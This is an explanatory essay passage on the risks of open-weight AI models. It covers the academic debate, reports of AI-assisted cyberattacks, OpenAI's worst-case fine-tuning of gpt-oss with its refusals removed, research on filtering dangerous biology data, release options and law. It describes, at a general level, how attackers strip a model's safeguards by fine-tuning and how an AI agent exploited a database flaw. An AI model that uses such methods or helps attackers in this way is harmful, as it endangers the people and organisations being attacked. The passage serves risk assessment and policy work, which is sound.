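Kapoor and colleagues emphasise what society would lose without open weights. Open models let users set their own rules for acceptable behaviour, rather than leaving the decision to the developer alone, and they support competition and research. Their group included many academics, as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which had an interest in open AI. Seger and colleagues argue that developers could provide many of the same benefits in less risky ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

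The two groups disagree more about what to do while the evidence is poor than about current models. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to establish the marginal risk. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risk before release and withhold the weights if it could be extreme, because nobody can undo a release. Seger and colleagues' argument is strongest for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and weaker for harms such as fraud, which society can observe and respond to as they grow.

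### What attackers are doing with open models

Since 2024, investigators have found the kind of evidence that the framework's fourth step lacked. In September 2026, David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, by then, the record number of software patches since June had not come with a comparable rise in attacks.

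On 24 November, Chismon and two colleagues reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers offer illicit access to models' paid interfaces.

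The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina by an attacker who gave the AI only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Loui said older models work well enough for many attackers because their safeguards are easy to overcome. CyberScoop cites the Chinese model DeepSeek as an open model that skilled users can turn into a powerful hacking tool.

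Criminals are using open models, but it is still hard to say how much risk the open weights add. The published reports don't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought more access to closed models, but the developers could then have detected and cancelled some of those accounts.

The NCSC also found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks. It said the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. Their activity was also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

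The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. This is a strong argument for improving basic defences, which work whether the attacker uses an open model or a closed one. It is less reassuring for organisations that have neglected them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that attackers could now find and exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated. Attackers can find in minutes an exposed password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Fixing everything quickly can also cause problems, and CyberScoop reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI seems to have contributed to outages in the United States.

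Open models can help defenders in similar ways. A power company can search its own code for flaws without sending it to an AI developer or having an outside filter block the work. It can also adapt a model to unusual equipment or run it on a network with no internet connection. These benefits are hard to measure because failed attacks often leave little evidence of what stopped them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

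Developers used to assess open models mainly by counting how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing and, separately, on hacking puzzles. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

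In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The hacking training achieved little. The model never refused the hacking tests in the first place, and most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or stopping too early. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but someone trying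 to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful help that would let a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model fell short of High in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open model already performed about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

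Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But they used small training sets and simple software tools, and didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might make the model more dangerous than they did. OpenAI also designed most of the tests and made the final judgement about its own product.

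The conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk also depended on how capable other models already were. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that, on one biology test, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in biology too, open models of similar ability could have been available by spring 2026.

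### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Attackers may find it harder to restore an ability that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without certain biology texts. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models.

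Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small language model then checked the rest and removed those it classified as risky. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

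O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They measured each model's knowledge with questions harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also created a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

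On that second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards.

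O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $200 even at $5 per chip per hour. They expect suitable training data to be a bigger obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made such passages less useful. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Still, an attacker who can find the right passage may learn little more from the model than from reading the passage.

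A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from.

More recent research gives some reason to think filtering could work in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, examines a more precise method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. Among models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger ones. Rathi and Radford also think a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently for approved users, while an attacker would find it expensive. But the models they tested were far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

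Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Researchers have since improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell how much protection the filter still provided without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

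Filtering may be least useful against hacking, the misuse the NCSC is now observing. Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap as an unsolved problem and raises the question of whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A model doesn't need specialist facts to write abuse, for example. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranked filtering among the most durable defences, but recommended combining it with others.

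### Options between closed and open

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping the weights secret forever and publishing them on the first day. Seger and colleagues recommend considering several alternatives, including gradual release and controlled access for researchers. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer publishes smaller versions first, or sells access before releasing the weights, and watches for misuse | The last stage is still irreversible, and misuse may take longer to appear |
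| Delayed release | The developer waits for a fixed period, or until defences improve | Researchers and customers get an older model |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers receive the weights or use a research interface | People outside recognised institutions may not qualify, and weights can leak |
| Capability threshold | The developer releases the weights only if the model stays below a set level of danger after hostile fine-tuning | The result depends on the tests and on who sets the level |
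| Filtered release | The public gets a version without certain knowledge, and approved users get the full one | Some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. CAISI and UK AISI were able to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but time for testing before release is useful only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the results are bad.

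These options can be combined. A company could sell access to a model for six months while outside evaluators fine-tune it on the company's servers, then release the weights if the model stays below the threshold. During those months, software makers could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had unrestricted access to it.

A delay achieves much less if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Caution matters most for the developer of the most capable open model, because its release gives attackers new capabilities. A company that is catching up adds less risk, though its model may still be cheaper to run or easier to modify. No developer can solve this problem alone, which is one reason Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

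### How the law treats open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the US Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open models.

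American developers can still publish weights without federal approval. The federal review of new models is voluntary, and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval, is only a proposal. That requirement would matter more for open weights than for a closed product, because the regulator could not undo a mistaken release.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from part of its rules. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

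Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers can lose the exemption if they charge for the model or require some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Kimi K3's revenue condition would probably disqualify it.

The exemption also ends at the Act's default threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 1/440 of the threshold. A model that used 100 billion weights for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. Even if anyone could download that model, its developer would have the same duties as the developer of a closed model that large, including reporting serious incidents and protecting the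 model against cyberattacks.

People who modify an open model face few of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally count as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.
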